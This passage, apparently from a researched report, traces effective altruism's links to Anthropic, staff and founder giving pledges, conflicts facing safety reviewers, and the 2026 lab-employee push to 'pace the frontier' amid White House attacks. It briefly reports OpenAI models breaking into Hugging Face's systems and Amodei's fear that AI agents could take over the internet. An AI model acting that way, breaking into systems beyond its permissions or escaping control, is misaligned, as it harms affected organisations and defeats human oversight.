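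Commenters also argued about whether it was fair to quote what she and Karnofsky had written about effective altruism on their 2017 wedding website. Several thought it was unfair, and one said that people had turned down leadership jobs in the movement because they did not want forum users picking over their personal lives. Others answered that she was helping to run a company that might reshape the world, and that a website for hundreds of guests was hardly private.

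The statements were therefore misleading, but calling them lies goes too far. How much this matters depends on what one expected of Anthropic. One commenter was surprised that anyone was surprised, because executives of companies worth $61.5 billion nearly always talk like this. That defense holds Daniela Amodei to the standard of an ordinary executive, which is less reassuring to anyone who trusts Anthropic with dangerous technology because they think its founders are unusually honest.

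### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

People inside the movement had been avoiding its name too. Ahmed and her colleagues had already seen forum users advise one another to leave it out of project descriptions. Some of the best-known training programmes, such as MATS and BlueDot, present themselves simply as AI safety organisations. An effective altruist label might put off people who want to make AI safe but don't care about malaria or factory farming, so the choice may have little to do with embarrassment.

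Several people in the dispute over candour thought that hiding connections to effective altruism had made the movement's reputation worse. Hiding a connection helps an individual avoid some awkward questions, but if most respectable members do it, the best-known effective altruist is Sam Bankman-Fried, who is in prison for fraud. They saw the movement's money, training and contacts as a shared resource that would get less support if the people who benefited from it never said so. One commenter was pleased that the Centre for Effective Altruism, at least, was talking about building up the brand.

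In November 2025 Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* summarises the funder's stated reasons. It had begun running funds in global health and economic development with several donors, and wanted people to stop confusing it with Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. It divided its work into funds for separate causes, including AI safety and animal welfare, and opened these funds to other donors. Its website invited people who planned to give more than $250,000 a year. Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised over $300 million for global health and wellbeing from other donors in the previous few years.

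The stated reasons for the name change concern donors rather than reputation, and the old name did not mention effective altruism either, so it would be a mistake to treat the change as another denial. Transformer is not a disinterested source, because Coefficient is its main funder, but the reasons fit what Coefficient did. The separate funds also suit someone who has just made a fortune from AI and wants to pay for safety research without joining a movement.

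Some effective altruists wanted more distance from Anthropic. One forum user objected to the company's role in advancing AI and to Dario Amodei's remarks about racing China. The user wanted the movement's organisations to keep Anthropic out of their conferences, take its vacancies off 80,000 Hours' job board and stop doing research with it. The Anthropic employee said that much of the strongest opposition to the company comes from people associated with the movement.

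### Karnofsky joins Anthropic

Karnofsky started work at Anthropic in January 2025, two months before his wife called the term outdated. The company did not announce the hire. Fortune learned of it from two people with direct knowledge and from his updated LinkedIn profile, and Anthropic then confirmed it (Mathews and Goldman 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*). His title was "member of technical staff", and he reported to Kaplan, the chief science officer.

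Despite his modest title, Karnofsky did important work on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the dangers of its most powerful models, and on safety planning for much more advanced systems. Transformer reports that he led development of a new version of the policy, which the company announced in February 2026. He was helping to write Anthropic's rules directly, after relying on persuasion as a member of OpenAI's board.

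Karnofsky's ties to the Amodeis make it hard to judge how he got the job. But he had spent about a decade running a major funder of AI safety research, and few people had thought about the subject for longer. He would have been a plausible candidate at any lab. A harder problem arises when safety rules would cost the company money. His wife is not his manager, but he would have to recommend restrictions on a business that she runs from day to day and in which his family holds a fortune.

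### How many staff have ties to the movement

In 2026 journalists made three rough counts of Anthropic staff with a public connection to effective altruism. The company's workforce was 5,300 in November, according to the Associated Press.

| What the journalists counted | Number | As a share of 5,300 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff registered for one effective altruism conference in San Francisco, early 2026 | Nearly 30 | Under 0.6% |
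| Current and former staff on the 10% pledge list (Wall Street Journal) | At least 50 | 0.9% |
| Current and former staff on the 10% pledge list (Financial Times) | More than 60 | 1.1% |

Transformer, which reported the conference figure, found that Anthropic had more than twice as many people registered as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined, which would put those four at fewer than 15 between them. This is the best evidence that Anthropic is unusual among the labs, because it compares them in the same way at the same event. The 30 Anthropic registrants were not necessarily all effective altruists. Three were recruiters, who may have gone to find staff. The company also had fewer employees in early 2026 than in November, so the true share was somewhat higher than the one in the table.

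The two newspapers probably got different totals because they matched names to the list differently. Infobae cites the Wall Street Journal's count, and Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* cites the Financial Times's. Both counts include former employees, so the shares in the table are too high for the present workforce. Neither count can include people who give a tenth of their income without signing anything, or who agree with the movement but don't give. Transformer estimates that dozens or even hundreds of Anthropic's employees have signed.

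The pledge is also a weak sign of what someone thinks about AI. Its wording was about fighting poverty in developing countries until 2014, when Giving What We Can widened it to improving the lives of others. The signatories include Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). But they also include Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

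On any of these counts, publicly identifiable effective altruists are a tiny minority at Anthropic, which makes Askell's remark sound more reasonable than her critics allowed. Yet roughly one in 100 people at Anthropic has signed the Giving What We Can pledge, compared with about one in 700,000 worldwide. The comparison exaggerates how unusual Anthropic is, because most of the world has never heard of Giving What We Can, but chance alone could not produce a gap that large.

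The share is also much higher among the founders. Three of the seven (Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Jack Clark) are on the pledge list, and a fourth, Mann, has another public tie to the movement. The movement mattered most when Anthropic was small, and the company has since hired thousands of people who joined when it was already famous and very rich. Two people could therefore truthfully give opposite answers about the company's ties to effective altruism if one described its founders and the other its staff.

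### What the founders and staff have promised to give

Anthropic's seven founders, who had long been interested in charity, had each promised to give away 80% of their equity. When the company listed its stock on 19 November 2026, those pledges were worth many billions of dollars. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that in a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei criticised wealthy people in technology who think philanthropy is bound to be fraudulent or useless, calling this attitude "cynical and nihilistic".

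The Associated Press values the seven promises at $112 billion at the offering price of $83 a share. The founders hold roughly equal stakes, so each has promised about $16 billion, which is 80% of a holding worth about $20 billion, and would keep about $4 billion. Each promise amounts to about 193 million shares, so its value changes by about $193 million for every dollar change in the share price.

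| Price | One founder's promise | All seven |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00, the offering price | $16.0 billion | $112 billion |
| $111.50, the first trade on 19 November | $21.5 billion | $150 billion |
| $91.88, the close on 27 November | $17.7 billion | $124 billion |

The price also fell briefly below $83 between the first and last of those trades. Any estimate of how much the founders will give therefore depends partly on how well Anthropic does. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014. At the offering price, a single founder could give twice that amount.

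None of this money is certain to reach a charity. Infobae reports that, according to the company's filing, the promise is voluntary and revocable and has no timetable. The founders could also put shares into private foundations or donor-advised funds. Donors to a donor-advised fund give up ownership of the money and usually get the tax benefit immediately, but can take years to choose which charities receive it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He still expects people who got rich from AI to give faster, because they think the technology brings both extreme danger and great promise.

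When Anthropic's employees donate equity, the company matches the gift with a class of shares called Class N. About half the staff take part, around 2,650 people, which is more than 40 times the number on the pledge list. Most of them presumably give because they want to help and the company adds to what they give, not because they belong to a movement. Many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, although some could sell in early 2026, when the company arranged for current and former staff to sell up to $6 billion of stock.

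The company has also set aside about 5% of its shares for the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, worth $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Dagens PS reports that the fund may get more shares if the company's value passes certain levels. The company itself made this commitment, so it does not depend on the seven founders keeping their own promises.

Charities began preparing long before the listing. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, argued on the movement's forum that if charities were about to receive a great deal of money, a dollar given before it arrived was worth more than one given after, and he planned his own giving accordingly. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work in future. Takvim reports that some Anthropic employees had invited charity representatives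 to the company's San Francisco offices to help them decide what to support, and that animal welfare was among the popular causes.

Not all of these donors will follow the movement's advice. The US Treasury secretary said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. GiveWell is very unlikely to recommend that over bednets, but the donation may be politically useful to a company that has fallen out with the president.

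### Whether safety groups can criticise their donors

Effective altruists had already had a bad experience depending on the success of a young company, FTX. Kaufman thinks Anthropic's donors are safer to depend on because the company sells a real product and nobody could reclaim gifts of honestly earned shares even if the price collapsed. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

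Many AI safety groups face a further problem because they are supposed to scrutinise Anthropic. The new Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that leading companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that the reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer names two nonprofits that could do this work: METR, which tests what AI models can do, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Karnofsky acknowledged the difficulty on LessWrong, writing that many Anthropic staff have friends in AI safety and that the staff "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers.

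If one founder gave 1% of the promised $16 billion in a year, the $160 million would be more than three times what all EA-backed AI safety research received in an average year from 2014 to 2020. A nonprofit reviewer could own no Anthropic shares and still depend on people who did. If its report caused the share price to fall by a tenth, the value of each founder's promise would fall by $1.6 billion. The nonprofit's staff would know where next year's budget was coming from, and might soften their wording without anyone threatening them.

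Donors can also influence the field by not funding certain groups. A forum user quoted by Transformer predicted that people who had made their money from AI would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". According to Transformer, much of the money is unlikely to go to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, or to Yudkowsky's institute. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. A refusal is weak evidence of that motive, since grantmakers turn down many applicants and may think that protests don't work. Karnofsky has also argued for getting companies to do more things that reduce risk without slowing them down. A donor who agreed with him would have an honest reason to pass over PauseAI, but outsiders would find it hard to tell that reason from a financial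 one.

The dependence goes back at least to Moskovitz, who invested early in Anthropic while the grantmaker he financed was the field's largest funder. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025, and a spokesperson told The New York Times that they wanted to avoid profiting personally. The move removes the temptation to protect their own wealth, but if the nonprofit still holds the shares, the money available for good causes still depends on Anthropic's share price.

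Hundreds of donors would at least be harder to please than one foundation, and some might want to fund tough criticism of their employer. Whether they do will depend partly on the advisers who help them choose what to fund. One forum user suggested a firewall between donors with a stake in Anthropic and the people who decide on grants. Donors could, for example, pay into a common fund without choosing which reviewers it supported. This would protect reviewers from an angry donor, but the fund could still lose value if Anthropic's shares fell, unless its managers sold donated shares as soon as they received them.

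## October 2025 to December 2026: developers back a means of slowing AI while the White House attacks effective altruism

Anthropic's leaders had already disowned the effective altruist label when Trump administration officials began to use it against them. The quarrel started in October 2025, after Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy and one of its co-founders, published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. Regulatory capture means getting an industry's rules written to suit one company.

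### From Sacks to Hegseth

The two sides fought over state laws as much as federal ones. The White House had backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Anthropic called "too blunt". When the ban failed, Anthropic became the only major lab to support SB 53, the transparency law that California passed a year after the veto of SB 1047. Sacks thought such laws would stifle startups, but SB 53 mostly concerns the leading labs, including Anthropic, so it seems poorly suited to holding back smaller rivals. His charge is fairer in one respect, because a company that already publishes its safety policies loses little when a law makes its competitors publish theirs. Axios thought both sides might be hypocrites, since Sacks came from technology investment and Anthropic was raising billions to build the technology that Clark said people should fear.

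Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, brought effective altruism into the argument. According to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that the EA and AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and was angry about its lost influence. A 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite supports him on the movement's politics, with 70% of its members leaning left. Hoffman, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys", while Musk sided with Sacks. Amodei tried to ease the dispute by praising Vice President JD Vance's views on AI.

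In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic lift all its safeguards on military use of Claude. The company refused because it was concerned about mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human involvement, according to Axios' *Former Trump official*. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, accused Amodei of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" and mocked the company's terms of service as "defective altruism". He declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said no military contractor could do business with it. Trump told the rest of the federal government to stop using its products.

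Effective altruism explains little of this dispute, since people who have never thought about existential risk can object to mass surveillance. In *Department of War*, a forum thread that reproduces Hegseth's statement, members of the movement disagreed about how to respond. One had "never been more proud" to belong to the movement. Another pointed out that Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons only because it thought the technology was not yet reliable. A third worried that effective altruists were making enemies of half of American politics for no benefit. Outside the movement, Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the Pentagon's order "attempted corporate murder".

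### What the lab employees asked for

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. A week later more than 1,100 employees of competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They added that society might need more time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

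They were asking for a means of slowing AI, not for a slowdown. Some news reports got this wrong, including Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* for CNN. An employee who thought AI was developing at the right speed could honestly sign the statement. Ball, who had since joined OpenAI, signed it. He did not know whether or when AI might need to be slowed down, but he thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. Other signatories were more alarmed. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world was in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

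Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks the drafters chose their words so that as many people as possible could sign. They wrote of "pacing" AI, avoided "pause" and "shutdown", and did not spell out the danger of extinction. Comparison with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter supports this. That letter called for a pause, and none of the three leading labs' heads signed it. This time Amodei signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. OpenAI committed to very little, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond.

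### How much of the workforce signed

The signatories included senior people at companies that compete fiercely for staff and customers. John Schulman, who had left Anthropic and become chief scientist of another lab, Thinking Machines, signed, as did Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the one lab that Mowshowitz found conspicuously missing. He also quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask of the share of staff who had signed by the evening of 28 July:

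| Employer | Signatures | Staff | Share | Senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
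| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | |

These shares are rough because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn and counted signatures by searching the statement's website for each company's name, which could also have counted mentions in the comments. akrolsmir (2026), who saved a copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list on the same day, counted 533 signatures from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The Google signatories include people in its cloud business and other divisions, so DeepMind's true share is probably below 1.9%. The list had grown to 1,224 names when Mowshowitz wrote about it the next day.

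The 4% of lab employees who signed the statement were not the only ones who agreed with it. The other 96% include people who opposed it, people who agreed but feared trouble at work, and people who were busy that week or never saw it. Nearly a quarter of the signatories in akrolsmir's copy (267 of 1,134) were anonymous, which suggests that many thought signing carried some risk. The risk was presumably smaller at Anthropic, where the chief executive had signed, and some employees there may have signed partly to please him. That could explain some of the gap between Anthropic and its competitors. Anthropic has also always attracted people who worry about AI, which explains another part of the gap.

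The organisers also seem to have concentrated on well-known researchers, according to Mowshowitz. Well over 4% of the most senior technical people signed, and they know more than most employees about how close the labs are to automating research. But people who sign open letters are not a random sample of senior researchers either. Nobody has held a secret ballot of all staff, which would be much more informative.

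The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, had about ten times as many signatures as the lab employees' 2024 letter in support of SB 1047, although the labs had hired a great many people since then and the request was milder. It had far less support among staff than the letter of November 2023, which 97% of OpenAI's employees signed to get Altman back. Those employees had their jobs and shares at stake that week, whereas signing the July statement brought no such reward.

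### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, announced that he had quit Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes his charge that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He went far beyond what the July signatories had asked for, suggesting that preventing a global race might require sacrifices, including "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

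*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Hubinger still works at the company, so his agreement is harder to dismiss as a grievance. Three days after Coxon's announcement, Joe Benton said that he too had left Anthropic, where he had worked on a safety team. He wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped between stopping, which would let less conscientious people take their place, and continuing, which might make them part of enormous harm. Effective altruists had argued for years about whether to take jobs at the labs, for much the same reasons.

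Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. He wrote that the industry "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He gave two reasons, according to Singh's *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, including at Anthropic, and this could get beyond human control. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had made him fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

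He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to the first, which was to give outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk staff. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) adds that the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's editorial control, although Anthropic could black out passages that were sensitive for security, legal or commercial reasons. The second step was for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards. American companies might need an antitrust waiver to do this, because competitors who agree to slow down together can look like a cartel. The third was global coordination that included China, perhaps with a "speed limit" on how fast AI could improve itself. Amodei was sceptical that this would happen.

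Amodei also thought American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over China, and he wanted to protect that lead by keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies. A critic could call this self-serving, since the plan would hold back his foreign competitors and restrain his American ones while Anthropic stayed near the front. But he also warned, about ten weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, that products like his own could cause a disaster, and a chief executive who cared only about the share price would probably have waited until after the sale.

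Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators similar access at OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", less than a year after siding with Sacks against Anthropic. Hassabis also called for slowing down. Outsiders could check whether Altman and Amodei gave evaluators access, whereas the statement on extinction that both had signed in May 2023 committed them to nothing.

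### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Two days after the essay appeared, Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Pentagon then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the ideology behind the push for AI safety "pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar but still advised Trump, described groups linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The administration feared that a slowdown would help China and could bring down a stock market that AI companies had pushed up.

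The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. The adviser blamed effective altruists for building an "AI-doom pipeline" and accused them of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also named Dario Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network, and described his sister's marriage to Karnofsky and Anthropic's other connections as "The Anthropic knot". One source close to the administration said Amodei embodied a "globalist approach to innovation".

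The personal connections are real, but Amodei was an early supporter of the movement, not a founder. The line about foreigners distorts the principle of impartial concern, which counts foreigners equally rather than putting them first. The line about shrimp has some basis. Rethink Priorities, the research group that surveyed Americans about the movement, has published estimates of how much different animals' welfare might matter. In the hostile account *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, DataRepublican reads these estimates as making 32 shrimp worth one human, but concedes that the researchers did not claim to have found absolute ratios.

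There were also critics besides Trump's allies. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, because in both cases a small enlightened group claimed special knowledge of the future and wanted to restrain everyone else for their own good (ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026)). This is a valid objection to experts who want power without accountability, but the July signatories had asked an elected government to act. Huang and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who both sell to AI developers, were trying to promote a more positive message about the technology. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and that their claims about AI safety were "bullshit".

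Some writers on the left thought the movement had been too kind to the rich. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argued that longtermism gave billionaires a moral excuse for amassing wealth and power, though it accepted that many effective altruists fund worthy projects. An October editorial in The Economist, republished in Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, was more favourable. It credited effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress, but said they had probably sped it up by helping to start several labs. It also argued that Trump's allies attacked effective altruists because that was easier than answering their argument.

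The movement's organisations responded mainly by trying to explain themselves. Zachary Robinson, a former Anthropic trustee who leads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand them. He saw the attention as an opportunity, and said that after several hard years "we're on an up right now", citing attendance at the EA Global conference in New York in October. He also said that effective altruism was not the same as AI safety, because global health had for years received much more of the movement's money. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

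### Whether effective altruists orchestrated the campaign

Within days of Coxon's resignation, right-wing accounts on X were asking whether he was part of a planned campaign, and began tracing the funding of groups that had called for a slowdown. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published by the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, made the most detailed case. According to the article, effective altruists used the Hugging Face incident, the July statement and Coxon's resignation to build public support for a government-imposed slowdown. The Stanford Review and the Bull Moose Project, a populist-conservative group that published *The $43 Billion Machine*, are both parties to this dispute, but their evidence deserves the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

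Some of it is good. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the July statement organisational support. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, had spoken at EA Global in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close ties to the movement. METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, also have strong ties to the movement through their founders and donors. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he used a new account with no followers to announce his resignation. Encode's general counsel and Kokotajlo were among the first to repost him. Coxon had clearly planned his announcement, and other people had probably helped.

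Coxon also had links to EA before he resigned. His name is on the Giving What We Can pledge list, and Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, reports that Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. Goertzel, an AI developer who opposes the movement, got this second-hand and calls the exact figure "online gossip". These links make it less likely that Coxon became alarmed only after seeing what happened inside the labs. They don't show that anyone told him to resign, and whistleblowers often speak to a newspaper before they go public.

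Other parts of the case are weaker:

- The Stanford Review wrote that the July signatories had called on the government to slow AI down. They had asked for tools that would make this possible.
- It named Jaan Tallinn as the current leader of the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders. He co-founded the institute, but its president is Max Tegmark, as Dossier's *The Missionaries of AI Doom*, another hostile account, correctly reports.
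- It tied Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, to the movement through a former employer and a donation to a political committee that Anthropic also funds. This says little about what Adler believes.

Tracing funding this way can link almost anyone in AI to effective altruism. Bankman-Fried was once a large investor in Semafor, which later published one of the sharpest criticisms of the movement's role at OpenAI. The donors do not all support one party, either. Tallinn has also given about $518,000 to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank.

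The Bull Moose Project published *The $43 Billion Machine* in late April 2026, according to its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026), so the report cannot show who organised a statement in July. The $43 billion combines about $5.9 billion that donors had already spent with $37.8 billion that they had promised. Buzzetti's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, rounded the first sum to $6 billion and described it as spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". But the report's own summary puts political donations at $611 million, about a tenth of the money spent. Most of the rest was grants, and Coefficient Giving's grants include large sums for malaria prevention and other global health work.

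The two documents also differ on who gave 99.8% of their political donations to Democrats. The summary attributes the figure to the whole group of donors, while the press release attributes it to Anthropic's founders, directors and employees. The founders pledged the promised money to charity, so the Bull Moose Project had no good reason to treat the whole sum as a political fund. It also underestimated the pledges, which were worth far more than $37.8 billion by the time of the stock listing.

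Most of the signatories do not appear to have come from effective altruist circles, which counts against the claim that the movement manufactured the concern. Anthropic, the lab with the closest ties to the movement, supplied nearly half of the signatures. But even if all of the 60 or so current and former Anthropic employees on the pledge list had signed, they would have accounted for only about one in nine of the company's signatures. The pledge list misses many sympathisers, so the true share was probably higher. Outside Anthropic, Pachocki, Chen and Zhao have no known tie to the movement, and each had a large professional stake in making AI more capable. Ball came from the Trump administration, and Altman, who endorsed Amodei's essay, had long criticised the movement. OpenAI's models also broke into another company, a reason for concern that no network of donors created.

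The writer Jasmine Sun offered a simpler explanation on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Much of the public was already angry about data centres and distrusted AI companies. After the Hugging Face incident, this anger merged with the safety researchers' warnings, and figures as far apart as Bernie Sanders and the commentator Tucker Carlson took an interest. Sun recalled that effective altruists had argued among themselves about whether to talk to such people. Their hesitation would be odd if they had planned to create a mass movement.

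People with ties to effective altruism helped organise the July statement and probably helped publicise Coxon's resignation, much as trade unions and churches organise campaigns. Some of this organising should have been more open, because voters are entitled to know who pays for such campaigns. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that Irreplaceable, a protest group that launched in August, paid organisers $2,000 a week without naming its donors, and that one of its strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety. But there is only poor evidence that the concern among senior researchers at competing companies came from effective altruists.

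### What the attacks changed at the labs

By late 2026 many AI developers openly held a worry that effective altruists had helped to spread, without using the movement's name or needing its approval. *Pacing the Frontier* did not mention effective altruism, and Altman could support slowing AI while disliking the movement. It is harder to say how many developers held the worry separately from the movement, because the drafters had left out anything that might put people off and no one asked the signatories what they thought of effective altruism. Some signatories, such as Hubinger, share the worry and have also signed the Giving What We Can pledge.

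The attacks do not seem to have made any lab abandon its public position on safety. Anthropic sued the government after Hegseth's order. It lost federal business, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon soon afterwards, so other companies may have concluded that refusing the government is expensive. In September, the same week the White House memo was circulating, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that no country or company could manage the risks alone. According to The Economist, on 28 September OpenAI scrapped plans to release a new model because it had seemed too dangerous in testing. Curi and Caputo thought the attacks might worry Anthropic's investors, but the company's share offering in November raised a record sum.

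The attacks could still have changed what the companies did in private. For example, they might have asked Congress for less or avoided hiring people from the movement. Outsiders would find it hard to detect such changes, or to tell whether the labs had slowed down. Amodei and Altman promised to let evaluators in, but neither promised a particular pace, and Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who appeared on *ModelTalk* with Sun, argued that nobody yet knows how to measure the frontier. Without a measure, a government could not enforce a speed limit, and a lab could not prove to its competitors that it was obeying one.
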